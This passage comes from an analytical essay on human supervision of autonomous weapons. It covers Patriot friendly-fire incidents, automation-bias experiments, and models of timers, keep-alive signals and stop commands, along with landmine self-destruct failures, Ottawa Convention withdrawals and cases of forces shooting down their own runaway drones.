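The Army's investigation, as Scharre quotes it, criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley traces this to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army was so pleased with Patriot's automatic mode that it gave operators less training and put less experienced crews at the controls. Much of the remaining training consisted of routine drills, which prepare operators poorly for a false track. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning about over-reliance on automation, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that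 happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but he wrote the warning 11 years before the deaths.

The Army has since taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and has added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. As of 2017, however, Hawley thought the training was still too short and that crews moved on before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience people considered that requirement met if anyone at all was at the controls. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. If so, a supervised weapon can become unsupervised even while its link to the operator is working.

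Patriot engaged 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Such errors were rare relative to the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew while 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. The risk per sortie is the natural measure for a pilot, but the share of engagements is more useful for judging supervisors, because they matter only once the system is about to fire. However, 11 engagements are too few for a reliable rate.

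### Automation bias

Psychologists call what happened to the Patriot crews automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice from the machine, as the operator did with the Tornado on Scharre's account. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. The supervisor of the gun in the minefield is more likely to make an error of omission, since mistaking a wounded soldier for an enemy would not normally trigger a fault warning.

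The largest experiment in a military setting is about errors of commission. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the suggestion was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it.

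Participants changed their answer after 23% of suggestions. When the suggestion came from the AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. According to the researchers' model, people with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

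The 23% includes people who took good advice, so it is not a measure of bias. Participants also found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5. Somebody who can barely tell the aircraft apart may be sensible to listen to an adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with people much closer to real operators. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the suggestion, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

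Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate from their model that cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%. Military training might explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and they answered three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap still remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

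An 8% chance of following bad advice is encouraging for advocates of human supervision, and far better than the blind trust that investigators found among Patriot crews. However, across human and AI advisers, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, and it is a reasonable response to that description. But an army will describe almost any weapon it fields as extensively tested, including one with a flaw that the tests missed.

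People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In their experiment, cadets and the public stuck with their own answers despite correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That number probably overstates distrust, because it seems to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where people's first answer was already right.

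The biggest gap in both experiments is that neither tested errors of omission. Participants knew that each picture required a decision, and the advice arrived while they were paying attention. The supervisor of a sentry gun may watch it work correctly for weeks and then have to notice, without any prompt, that it has begun to attack the wrong people. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect such sustained vigilance. He writes that operators who have stopped controlling a machine directly are slower to detect a problem and then take longer to work out what to do about it. UNIDIR cites similar findings from aerospace, where more autonomy sometimes increases users' mental workload and leaves them struggling to understand what the machine is doing.

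Making the weapon more reliable could make its supervisor more prone to error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An army therefore can't estimate the risk by multiplying a gun's low failure rate by the rate at which supervisors miss failures in training, where instructors cause failures deliberately. This isn't a reason to prefer an unreliable gun, since its supervisor would have to intervene more often.

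### Preventing the tenth attack

Scharre accepts that supervisors often miss the first failure and argues that they can still limit the harm that follows. The people in the loop did not prevent either Patriot shootdown, but he points out that they then stopped the weapon, and that the faults behind the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred.

The events of 2003 support him up to a point, since Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft rather than 20. But the first correction, putting the launchers on standby, did not prevent the second shootdown. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The shootdowns ended after the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view took Patriot out of the fight. These corrections took more than a week, and people learned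 of the mistakes from the loss of aircraft rather than from their displays. Such slow correction still limited the harm because Patriot fired only 11 times in the whole campaign, whereas the gun in the worked example fires 11 times in under four minutes.

Whether a supervisor can prevent the tenth wrong attack also depends on why they missed the first. If their chance of noticing the fault doesn't depend on what they missed before, even a rather poor supervisor can prevent most of the harm. A supervisor with a one-in-five chance, after each bad burst, of noticing the fault and halting the gun before the next one has an 87% chance of stopping it before the tenth, and expected casualties fall from 3 to about 0.5.

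Suppose instead that one supervisor in five notices the fault after the first burst, while the other four believe the display and never notice. The chance of catching the first bad burst is still one in five, but expected casualties are now 2.4. Scharre's defence works well if supervisors miss failures through brief lapses of attention, but badly if they miss them through a mistaken belief. Somebody who thinks the gun is shooting at enemies will take the second burst as a sign that more enemies have arrived. Automation bias can produce either kind of miss, but trusting a system without question leads to the kind caused by mistaken belief.

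Correcting a mistaken belief takes information that does not come from the machine's own judgement. Scharre gives two examples of people who had it. In 1999, during the Kosovo air campaign, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile towards what they believed was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's nose became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

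The F-15E crew could see the target for themselves, and Petrov had knowledge of war that was not built into the warning system. Each also had a single decision to make and gave it their full attention. The supervisor of the gun in the minefield could be in a similar position if the screen showed live video, in which a wounded soldier waving for help would be recognisable, or if the soldiers' unit called by radio. But a supervisor who sees only a map with a red mark labelled "hostile" has little more information than the Patriot crews had, and would probably make the same mistake.

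A supervised gun keeps firing if its supervisor is distracted, confused or dead, whereas a semi-autonomous gun stops because it needs a person's approval to fire. The advantage of requiring approval disappears if the person approves every request out of habit.

The communication link to the gun matters at least as much as the supervisor. For the supervisor who halts the gun after 60 seconds, a 10% chance that the stop command doesn't get through nearly doubles expected casualties, from 0.3 to 0.57. A 50% chance raises them to 1.65. The link is also more likely to be dead when the gun is malfunctioning.

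In the minefield, the supervisor has already lost the link to the gun. Even a perfectly trained supervisor who had live video until then can do nothing more remotely, so expected casualties are 3, the same as with no supervisor. If the gun had needed approval for each burst, it would probably have stopped firing when the link failed.

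## Timers, boundaries and stop commands, and what landmines show about them

Designers can limit even a weapon that needs no approval to fire by fitting it with a timer, confining it to an area, loading it with less ammunition, or making it disarm when its operators' signals stop arriving. The third premise is that these limits don't prevent all of the harm. If they always worked, a runaway weapon would soon stop by itself and nobody would have to enter the minefield.

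### Six limits on the gun

A stop command leaves the weapon running unless a signal arrives, so it is useless once the link is dead.

A keep-alive signal makes stopping the default. The operators' transmitter repeats a permission every few seconds, and the weapon disarms if none arrives within a set period, so a jammed radio stops the gun. Many trains work on the same principle, with a pedal or handle that the driver must keep pressing. But if a computer sends the signal automatically, its arrival shows that the radio works, not that anyone is supervising the weapon. Even a supervisor who has to hold down a switch will keep holding it if they mistakenly believe that the gun is shooting at enemies.

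A timer disarms the weapon at a set time and needs no radio. It fails if the clock stops or the mechanism it triggers doesn't work. Someone also has to choose the setting in advance. An army that needs the gun all night will set the timer for at least that long, although the gun in the worked example can use up its ammunition in ten minutes.

A geographic boundary keeps the machine from moving or firing outside a permitted area. If it relies on satellite navigation, an enemy can feed it a false position. A mechanical end-stop, which limits how far the barrel can turn, needs no navigation, but according to Richard Young's information, the gun at Lohatlha had none. Neither kind of boundary protects people inside the area, such as the two wounded soldiers.

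An ammunition limit is the most dependable of the six, since no fault can make a gun fire rounds it doesn't carry. But it also reduces the gun's useful work, and somebody has to resupply it more often. A designer could instead load all 450 rounds and have a counter pause the gun after every 90 until a person renews its permission to fire. Defense One proposes something similar, "human circuit breakers" for weapons, based on a stock market safeguard. In May 2010 an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs, and a leading US share index lost nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices plunge. A counter is closer to the stock market version than Defense One's proposal is, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

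Lost-link programming determines whether a machine returns, waits or continues when it loses contact. A robot that returns may drive over a mine, or arrive among its own troops while still armed and faulty. A robot that waits is safer only if it also disarms, in which case it behaves like one with a keep-alive signal. Programming a machine to continue places no limit on it, and drones with last-mile autonomy are designed to do this.

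The table applies these limits to the gun from the worked example, which has 30 bursts, each with a 10% chance of hitting someone. It assumes that the link fails just as the gun starts attacking wrongly, that people remain exposed, and that the limit works perfectly.

| Limit | Expected casualties, one burst every 20 seconds | Expected casualties, one burst every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command, or programming to continue | 3 | 3 |
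| Boundary, for people inside it | 3 | 3 |
| Timer with one hour left | 3 | 1.2 |
| Only 90 rounds loaded | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keep-alive signal with a 60-second limit | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The timer doesn't limit the fast gun, which runs out of ammunition long before the hour is up. The keep-alive signal allows the least harm, but it is also the limit most likely to disarm a gun whose only fault is a bad radio connection.

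### When a keep-alive signal is worth its cost

Consider a weapon that has just lost contact with its operators. Let *f* be the chance that it runs away while out of contact, and *H* the harm it does if that happens. With only a stop command, the weapon carries on and the expected harm is *f* × *H*. With a keep-alive signal, it disarms and the army suffers a loss *L*, such as a wasted mission or an undefended position. Ignoring the short delay before the weapon disarms, the keep-alive signal is better only if

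*fH* > *L*.

*H* must be more than 1/*f* times as large as *L*. If *f* is 1 in 1,000, a runaway must be more than 1,000 times as bad as a disarmed mission.

How demanding that condition is depends mostly on *L*. If a gun guarding an empty road shuts down for an hour, the army may lose almost nothing. But if the gun is covering a platoon's retreat and someone would probably die if it shut down, the condition can't realistically be met, because a gun with 450 rounds will not hit anywhere near 1,000 people.

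For the fast gun in the table, the keep-alive signal reduces expected casualties per runaway from 3 to 0.3, so it prevents 2.7. At an *f* of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.0027 casualties prevented per lost link. The signal is therefore worth having only if disarming the gun causes fewer than about one casualty in every 370 lost links.

However, 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for a gun whose link has already failed. In the earlier illustration, a gun attacked wrongly on one mission in 1,000 and its commands failed on one in 100. If the two faults are independent, *f* is 1 in 1,000. But suppose that whatever corrupts the targeting also blocks the commands half the time, while commands still fail on one mission in 100 overall. Then 100,000 missions include 1,000 with failed commands, and 50 of those are runaways, so *f* is 1 in 20. A runaway now has to do only 20 times as much harm as a disarmed mission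 to justify the keep-alive signal, which is worth having if disarming causes fewer than about one casualty per seven lost links. An enemy who jams the radio while feeding the gun false data could raise *f* further.

Jamming also makes the keep-alive signal more expensive. Once an enemy learns that jamming disarms the gun, it has a reason to jam more. If it jams five times as often, the army suffers *L* five times as often, and the required ratios rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and from 20 to 100. (This is part of the military argument for letting weapons fight on without a link.)

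Designers can reduce *L* by letting the weapon go longer without a signal before it disarms, so that driving behind a hill doesn't shut it down. But a longer limit also lets a runaway do more damage, and ten minutes would be enough for the fast gun to use all its ammunition. Designers can also let the gun rearm itself when the signal returns. This makes a short interruption much less of a problem, but a fault might also trigger the rearming.

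All of this assumes that the limit doesn't depend on the part that failed. A software error that blocks stop commands could also keep the gun from detecting a missing permission. A separate trigger switch is safer if it stays closed only while the permission lasts. When the permission stops, a spring opens the switch and cuts power to the trigger, so most faults in the switch's circuit leave the gun disarmed. Even this switch would not stop a purely mechanical fault like the one at Lohatlha, if the official account is right.

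### Rules for weapons that outlast control

Users normally lose control of a landmine or sea mine shortly after laying it. Mines therefore provide the longest record of how weapons perform in the field when they stay dangerous after their users can no longer stop them, and of how mechanisms meant to end that danger perform.

The 1907 Hague treaty on sea mines, whose text the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes, allowed unanchored mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. Much like modern limits, the rule for unanchored mines is a timer that starts when control ends, and the rule for anchored mines is a geographic boundary that needs no map. The treaty was much weaker on mines that stayed anchored. States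 only had to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and, as soon as military needs allowed, to warn shipowners about mines no longer under surveillance.

The treaty applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined it. According to a later study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced customary law. It covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a passing ship without touching it.

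The rules for landmines are more precise about what a cut-off does. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which belongs to the same UN convention as the talks on autonomous weapons, distinguishes three kinds of cut-off. Self-destruction destroys the munition. Self-neutralization makes it inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as its battery. The GGE on LAWS draft includes all three among its suggested measures for autonomous weapons.

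Self-destruction would mean fitting the gun in the minefield with an explosive charge that wrecks it. People outside the minefield could see that the danger was over, but the charge might injure the wounded soldiers, and the army would lose the robot. Self-neutralization, such as a lock on the trigger, would do less harm, but people outside could not see whether it had worked. The gun already has a slow form of self-deactivation, because its battery will run out.

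*Amended Protocol II* limits failures in anti-personnel mines (those set off by a person's presence or contact) delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation must disable at least 990 of them. It can do so because it relies on the battery running down, which happens even if the self-destruct clock has stopped.

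Mines that soldiers lay by hand don't have to meet this standard if they are in a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor, and if the soldiers clear them before leaving. The protocol thus allows a fence and human supervision in place of a timer. But if an enemy attack forces the soldiers out and makes compliance impossible, their duties to guard and clear the area lapse until they regain control of it. Mines without timers can then stay live and unguarded for years. A runaway gun poses the same problem, because human supervision may fail when a timer would be most useful.

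### How the timers performed in Kuwait

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, quotes an Army manual on how self-destructing mines scattered by aircraft and artillery are supposed to work. Each mine must receive two signals at launch before it can arm. One is usually physical, such as spin, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay for it to come to rest, the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% fail the test and explode immediately. The others stay live until something sets them off or their time runs out, which on most models is after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. They self-destruct after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after three hours and 12 minutes. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery should be dead within 120 days.

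The Pentagon had evidence for its claim that 99.99% of these mines self-destruct as intended. Over 14 years, testers had tried almost 67,000 of them at a proving ground and found no live mines afterwards. That many successes make a failure rate above about one in 22,000 unlikely.

Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War suggested a much higher failure rate. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines, nearly all of them dropped from aircraft. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, and CMS reported finding 1,977 of these mines in that sector, about 1.7% of the total US forces reported using.

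The Department of Defense called this data unreliable. It said CMS had misidentified ordnance, noting that the company reported finding 746 RAAM anti-tank mines when US forces had fired only 432. This is a fair objection to the RAAM figure, but even if all 746 were mistakes, 1,231 mines would remain, about 100 times as many as expected. According to GAO, the Pentagon supplied no alternative count, and its own manager for mine programmes, who had visited the clearance, thought CMS's methods and records were thorough and accurate. The Army manual also puts the self-destruct failure rate for scatterable mines at 2% to 5%. For 118,000 mines, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,900 failures, so the CMS count does not look unusually high.

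The GAO report does not establish why so many failed. US forces may have used many more mines than they recorded. Ground conditions may also have contributed. According to Army manuals, self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces, and between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines land on their edges. In Kuwait, wind also buried mines that had landed on the surface. Mines can succeed in tens of thousands of proving-ground tests that leave out many of these conditions, much as testing of the F-22 did not reveal its trouble at the date line.

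Some failures were more dangerous than others. In a later test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode. Another 24 had never armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. This supports designing a weapon so that most of its faults leave it harmless. One dangerous mine in 564 is a higher rate than the claimed one in 10,000, although a single case is weak evidence.

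It's also unclear how many of the 1,977 mines in Kuwait could still work as mines after their batteries should have died. If 1.7% was the true failure rate, the mines would have met the 10% limit that *Amended Protocol II* set five years later. But a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive. Former CMS staff told GAO they had seen what they thought were American mines explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, perhaps because of the desert heat.

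Armed forces do not trust these timers when someone has to approach the mine. Disposal teams are supposed to wait 22 days before dealing with a failed Gator, the main type that aircraft dropped in 1991. That is the longest timer setting plus a 50% safety margin, and even then they normally blow the mine up from a distance. After tests showed that another munition, the SLAM, did not self-destruct at the selected time, the Army suspended its use and told personnel "never to approach an M2 SLAM that has been armed".

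A timer is also of little use to people who don't know when somebody set it. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, so ground units manoeuvred in minefields they knew nothing about. After the war, Army officials wanted mines that soldiers could turn on and off remotely. This would in effect add a stop command to the timer, so that a unit that had to cross a minefield immediately wouldn't have to wait 15 days. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, though GAO notes that mines or other munitions of unknown type caused some casualties.

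The hazard may have recurred in 2026. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that weapons experts identified mines in photographs from southern Iran as an American type from the Gator system. Iranian state television said several people had been killed, and US Central Command declined to comment. A timer can endanger people nearby even when it works correctly. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that such a mine could self-destruct hours or days after landing, near someone who didn't know it was there.

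### Why a timer does not satisfy the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they have timers. Its members may not use, produce, stockpile or acquire them.

One reason for a total ban is that some mines remain dangerous after their timers should have destroyed them. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that modern anti-personnel mines can have self-destruct mechanisms, but that technical failures and other factors mean the risk to civilians never disappears completely. A timer also doesn't help a mine distinguish a child from a soldier during the hours or days before it expires. A total ban is also easier to check. Two parts of the US government could not agree on how often American mines had failed in Kuwait, even after a company had cleared and counted them, so it's hard to see how other countries could verify a promised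 failure rate.

Landmine Monitor, which tracks the mine ban treaty, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Of those whose status was known, 84% were civilians. The count does not separate mines with timers from mines without them, so it shows the harm long-lived weapons can do but not how often timers fail.

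The Ottawa Convention lost its first members at the end of 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, leaving about 162 states. All five cited the threat from Russia. Poland's government argued that observing humanitarian restrictions Russia ignores creates a dangerous military imbalance, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said any war would bring anti-personnel mines to Polish territory anyway, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mail.ru's *СМИ* (2026).

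The timing of the withdrawals also has a legal explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains that a withdrawal takes effect after six months, provided the state does not enter an armed conflict in the meantime. A state that expects to want mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not leave before the war, and now claims to have suspended the treaty until the war ends. Campaigners reject this claim because the treaty prohibits use "under any circumstances", as a speaker noted at the event recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025).

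None of the five governments' stated reasons for withdrawing depends on timers having become more reliable. The withdrawals are better evidence on the sixth premise, about the military disadvantage of restraint, because they show that states may abandon a strict limit they accepted for years when they feel threatened. An army could likewise abandon a keep-alive signal if losing the signal kept disarming its guns.

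### Where a gun differs from a mine

Welsh (2017), in *Three ways robots can save lives in war*, argues that delegating lethal decisions to machines is nothing new. His example is Fort McAllister, where Confederate mines killed several Union soldiers in 1864. He thinks that replacing physical machinery with computers does not change the basic moral choice. Even if he is right about the morality, the comparison is a limited guide to how much harm a failure can do.

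A mine responds to pressure, a tripwire or a vehicle's magnetic field, and it can generally explode only once. It does not move or choose among targets. An autonomous gun can pick out people hundreds of metres away and carries enough ammunition for 30 bursts. If it can also drive, nobody can rely on a record of where soldiers left it to find it. A failed cut-off can therefore do more harm on a gun than on a mine.

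In other ways the gun has the advantage. An army might field 20 guns where it would scatter 100,000 mines, so there are fewer cut-offs to fail. The army can also test a gun's trigger lock thousands of times and check it again before every mission, whereas testing a mine's self-destruct mechanism destroys the mine. A gun can also carry a better clock and a second, independent cut-off without adding much to its price. With careful engineering, its cut-off could be considerably more reliable than the ones in Kuwait. But an army has less reason to set a short timer on an expensive robot that it wants to keep using, and every extra hour gives a faulty gun more time to fire.

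Suppose a gun's cut-off fails about once in 60 times, as the count from Kuwait suggests for mines. If the gun runs away on one mission in 1,000 and the two faults are independent, both happen on one mission in 60,000. A commander deciding whether to use the gun might reasonably accept that risk. But the rescuers at the edge of the minefield face a gun that has already run away. If its timer has not yet expired, the chance that the cut-off will fail is one in 60, or higher if the fault that corrupted the targeting also damaged the cut-off. If the gun is still firing after the timer should have stopped it, the cut-off has already failed. The rescuers could then keep their distance for days, as a disposal team does with a failed mine, but the wounded soldiers may not live that long.

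## When people have attacked their own side's machines

The fourth premise is that stopping a runaway weapon from outside can get people killed, even when nobody enters the minefield. This matters if the gun's built-in limits have failed and the wounded soldiers can't wait, because destroying the gun from a distance then seems the obvious next step. The table compares five of the better-documented cases in which armed forces attacked their own side's machines.

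| Machine | Armed? | Why its own side attacked it | Weapon used | What happened to the machine | Harm on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy target drone, California, 1956 | No | It was out of control near Los Angeles | 208 unguided rockets | Every rocket missed and it ran out of fuel | Brush fires, damaged homes and vehicles |
| US Patriot battery, Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Its radar had locked on to an American F-16 | One radar-homing missile | It lost its radar | No casualties |
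| US Reaper drone, Afghanistan, 2009 | Yes | It was about to leave Afghan airspace | One air-to-air missile | It lost its engine, then its controllers crashed it | None reported |
| Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 drone, Kyiv, 2023 | Apparently not | It was out of control over the capital | Small arms and missiles | Destroyed | Two fires |
| Russian S-70 drone, eastern Ukraine, 2024 | Unclear | It was flying into Ukrainian-held territory | Air-to-air missile | Destroyed | Several damaged houses |

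None of these five attacks is known to have killed anyone, so the record gives the fourth premise less direct support than one might expect. But five is a very small sample. Even if each attack had a 45% chance of killing somebody, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did. How close each attack came to killing people is more informative than the death count.

### 208 rockets and no hits

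The only attack that failed was also the one that came closest to killing bystanders. On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an unmanned Hellcat, a Second World War fighter it had converted to fly by radio control, from Point Mugu on the coast of southern California. The aircraft was a target for missile tests over the Pacific, but it stopped responding and turned towards Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a broken receiver in the aircraft.

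The Navy called for help, and the Air Force sent two Scorpion jets. Their crews had orders to shoot the drone down before it could do any harm, according to The X-Hunters, a group that searches for old crash sites. They waited for it to leave populated areas, but when they tried to fire, a flaw in their aiming computer kept the rockets from launching. The computer had replaced the jets' gun sights, so the crews had to aim their unguided rockets by eye. Each crew fired three salvos, and every rocket missed. The drone ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and crashed in the desert east of Palmdale. The episode lasted several hours.

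The rockets started fires near Castaic and Newhall, some close to oil fields and a factory that made munitions and rocket fuel. In Palmdale, shrapnel flew through the front window of a house, bounced off the ceiling and went through a wall while a woman and her six-year-old son were at home. Another rocket hit the road in front of a moving car, splintering its windscreen and bursting a tyre. About 1,000 acres burned, and 500 firefighters needed two days to control the fires.

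The rockets therefore did far more damage than the drone. The first salvo may still have been reasonable, because the drone had just turned back towards Los Angeles and nobody knew where it would come down. The last salvos are harder to defend, because by then every earlier rocket had missed and the drone was flying away from the city towards a smaller town, although it might have turned back again.

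The figure of 208 misses makes the drone seem harder to hit than it was. Rockets in the same salvo share the same aiming error, so the crews had something closer to six attempts. Guided missiles have done much better since, and the attacks on the Patriot radar and the Reaper each took only one missile. But a shot that misses still has to land somewhere, and one aimed at a gun in a minefield will land near the gun, where the wounded soldiers may be lying.

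### Shooting down a drone over a city

Shooting down a drone can also endanger people below. At about 8 pm on 4 May 2023, the Ukrainian Air Force lost control of a Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made drone that can carry small guided bombs, during a scheduled flight in the Kyiv region. It sent mobile fire groups to destroy the drone because leaving it over the capital could have had "unwanted consequences", according to the statement in Espreso's *Ukraine's air defense downs Bayraktar over Kyiv*.

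The Aviationist (2023) reports that the defenders fired small arms and missiles for 15 to 20 minutes before they brought the drone down. That is a long time to shoot at an aircraft that isn't trying to escape. Kyiv cancelled its air raid alert at 8:33, so the drone was probably out of control for about half an hour at most.

The debris apparently started two fires, but nobody was hurt. One fire covered 50 square metres of a four-storey building, which was empty according to Euronews' *Ukraine shoots down its own drone over Kyiv* (2023), and the other covered five square metres in another district. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* notes that the building seemed to be miles from where the missile had struck. The likely explanation is that a drone flies on for at least a few kilometres after a hit, as Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said in Ukrinform's *Downed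 Bayraktar TB2 was only drone in Kyiv airspace*. Whoever shoots one down over a city therefore has little control over where it lands.

Ihnat also said that there had been "no other options", which is too strong. The drone did not appear to carry weapons, and the defenders could have followed it and hoped that it would leave the city. But it would have come down somewhere eventually, and a drone that crashes with fuel aboard can start a fire even if nobody shoots it down. The Air Force had to compare the risk from debris with the risk from an uncontrolled crash, and the harmless outcome doesn't show which was larger.

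The official account may also be wrong. The War Zone finds it plausible and says that shooting down wayward friendly drones is standard practice. However, it does not rule out that the defenders mistook the TB2 for a Russian drone, since some Russian drones fly in a similar way and Russia had attacked Kyiv with drones the night before. That would make the shootdown another failure to recognise a friendly aircraft, like the Patriot shootdowns.

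### Keeping a machine away from a border or an enemy

Commanders may also destroy a machine because of where it is going. On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost its satellite link to a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone had a 66-foot wingspan and carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. Its pilot, at a base in the United States, tried repeatedly to regain control. Chivers, Gall and colleagues describe what happened next in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, using leaked military reports. As a last resort, commanders ordered an F-15E fighter to shoot the drone down before it entered Tajikistan. Ground controllers chose an unpopulated area, and the fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the drone's engine.

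The satellite link then came back. The $13 million aircraft had no engine and could not be saved, but its controllers steered it into a remote mountainside. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* said there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property.

This is the most successful of the five attacks, but it depended on the Reaper's movement, which let commanders wait until it was over empty ground. The people outside the minefield can't do the same, because a stationary gun will never move away from the people near it. Operators who still have a link to a drone can bring it down over empty ground without firing at all. When a Predator, a smaller drone, lost its engine on another flight over Afghanistan, its controllers deliberately crashed it on an unpopulated mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

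The return of the link also complicates the case for acting quickly. If it had come back a few minutes earlier, nobody would have needed to shoot. But commanders could not have known it would, and they had to act before the border was reached. The people outside the minefield face a similar problem. Their radio might start working again, but waiting for it leaves the wounded soldiers without treatment.

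Russia seems to have had a more purely military motive on 5 October 2024, when one of its fighters shot down an S-70, a large stealthy attack drone, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The drone had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024). According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*, it was reportedly one of only two prototypes and had taken off on a test flight with a piloted Su-57 fighter. The fighter that shot it down is believed to have been an Su-57 too. The Express Tribune mentions jamming as a possible reason for the loss of control, but the cause has not been confirmed.

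British defence intelligence thought it likely that Russia had destroyed the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. If so, the plan only partly worked, because the wreckage fell on the Ukrainian side, where it may still be useful to anyone studying Russian drones. It also damaged several houses, but a local official quoted in Hromadske's *Ukrainian troops shoot down a Russian plane* said nobody was hurt. The S-70 can carry up to 2.8 tonnes of missiles and bombs, according to LB.ua (2024). If it had been fully loaded, the crash could have been much worse for residents.

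A commander who destroys a machine to keep it from the enemy may accept more risk to the people below than one who destroys it to protect them. This matters in the minefield case because an army may want to destroy a runaway gun for reasons unrelated to the wounded soldiers, such as keeping its software secret.

### The one machine that might have fired

The Reaper was armed, but it could not choose targets and fire by itself. The Patriot battery was the only one of the five machines that threatened to attack anyone. On 24 March 2003, the day after Patriot shot down the British Tornado, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired one radar-homing HARM missile in response. According to Fox News, US Central Command said the missile damaged the radar and there were no American casualties. *The Washington Post*, as quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly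 Forces* (2003), said that the Patriot had "prepared to fire" and that the F-16's response might have saved lives.

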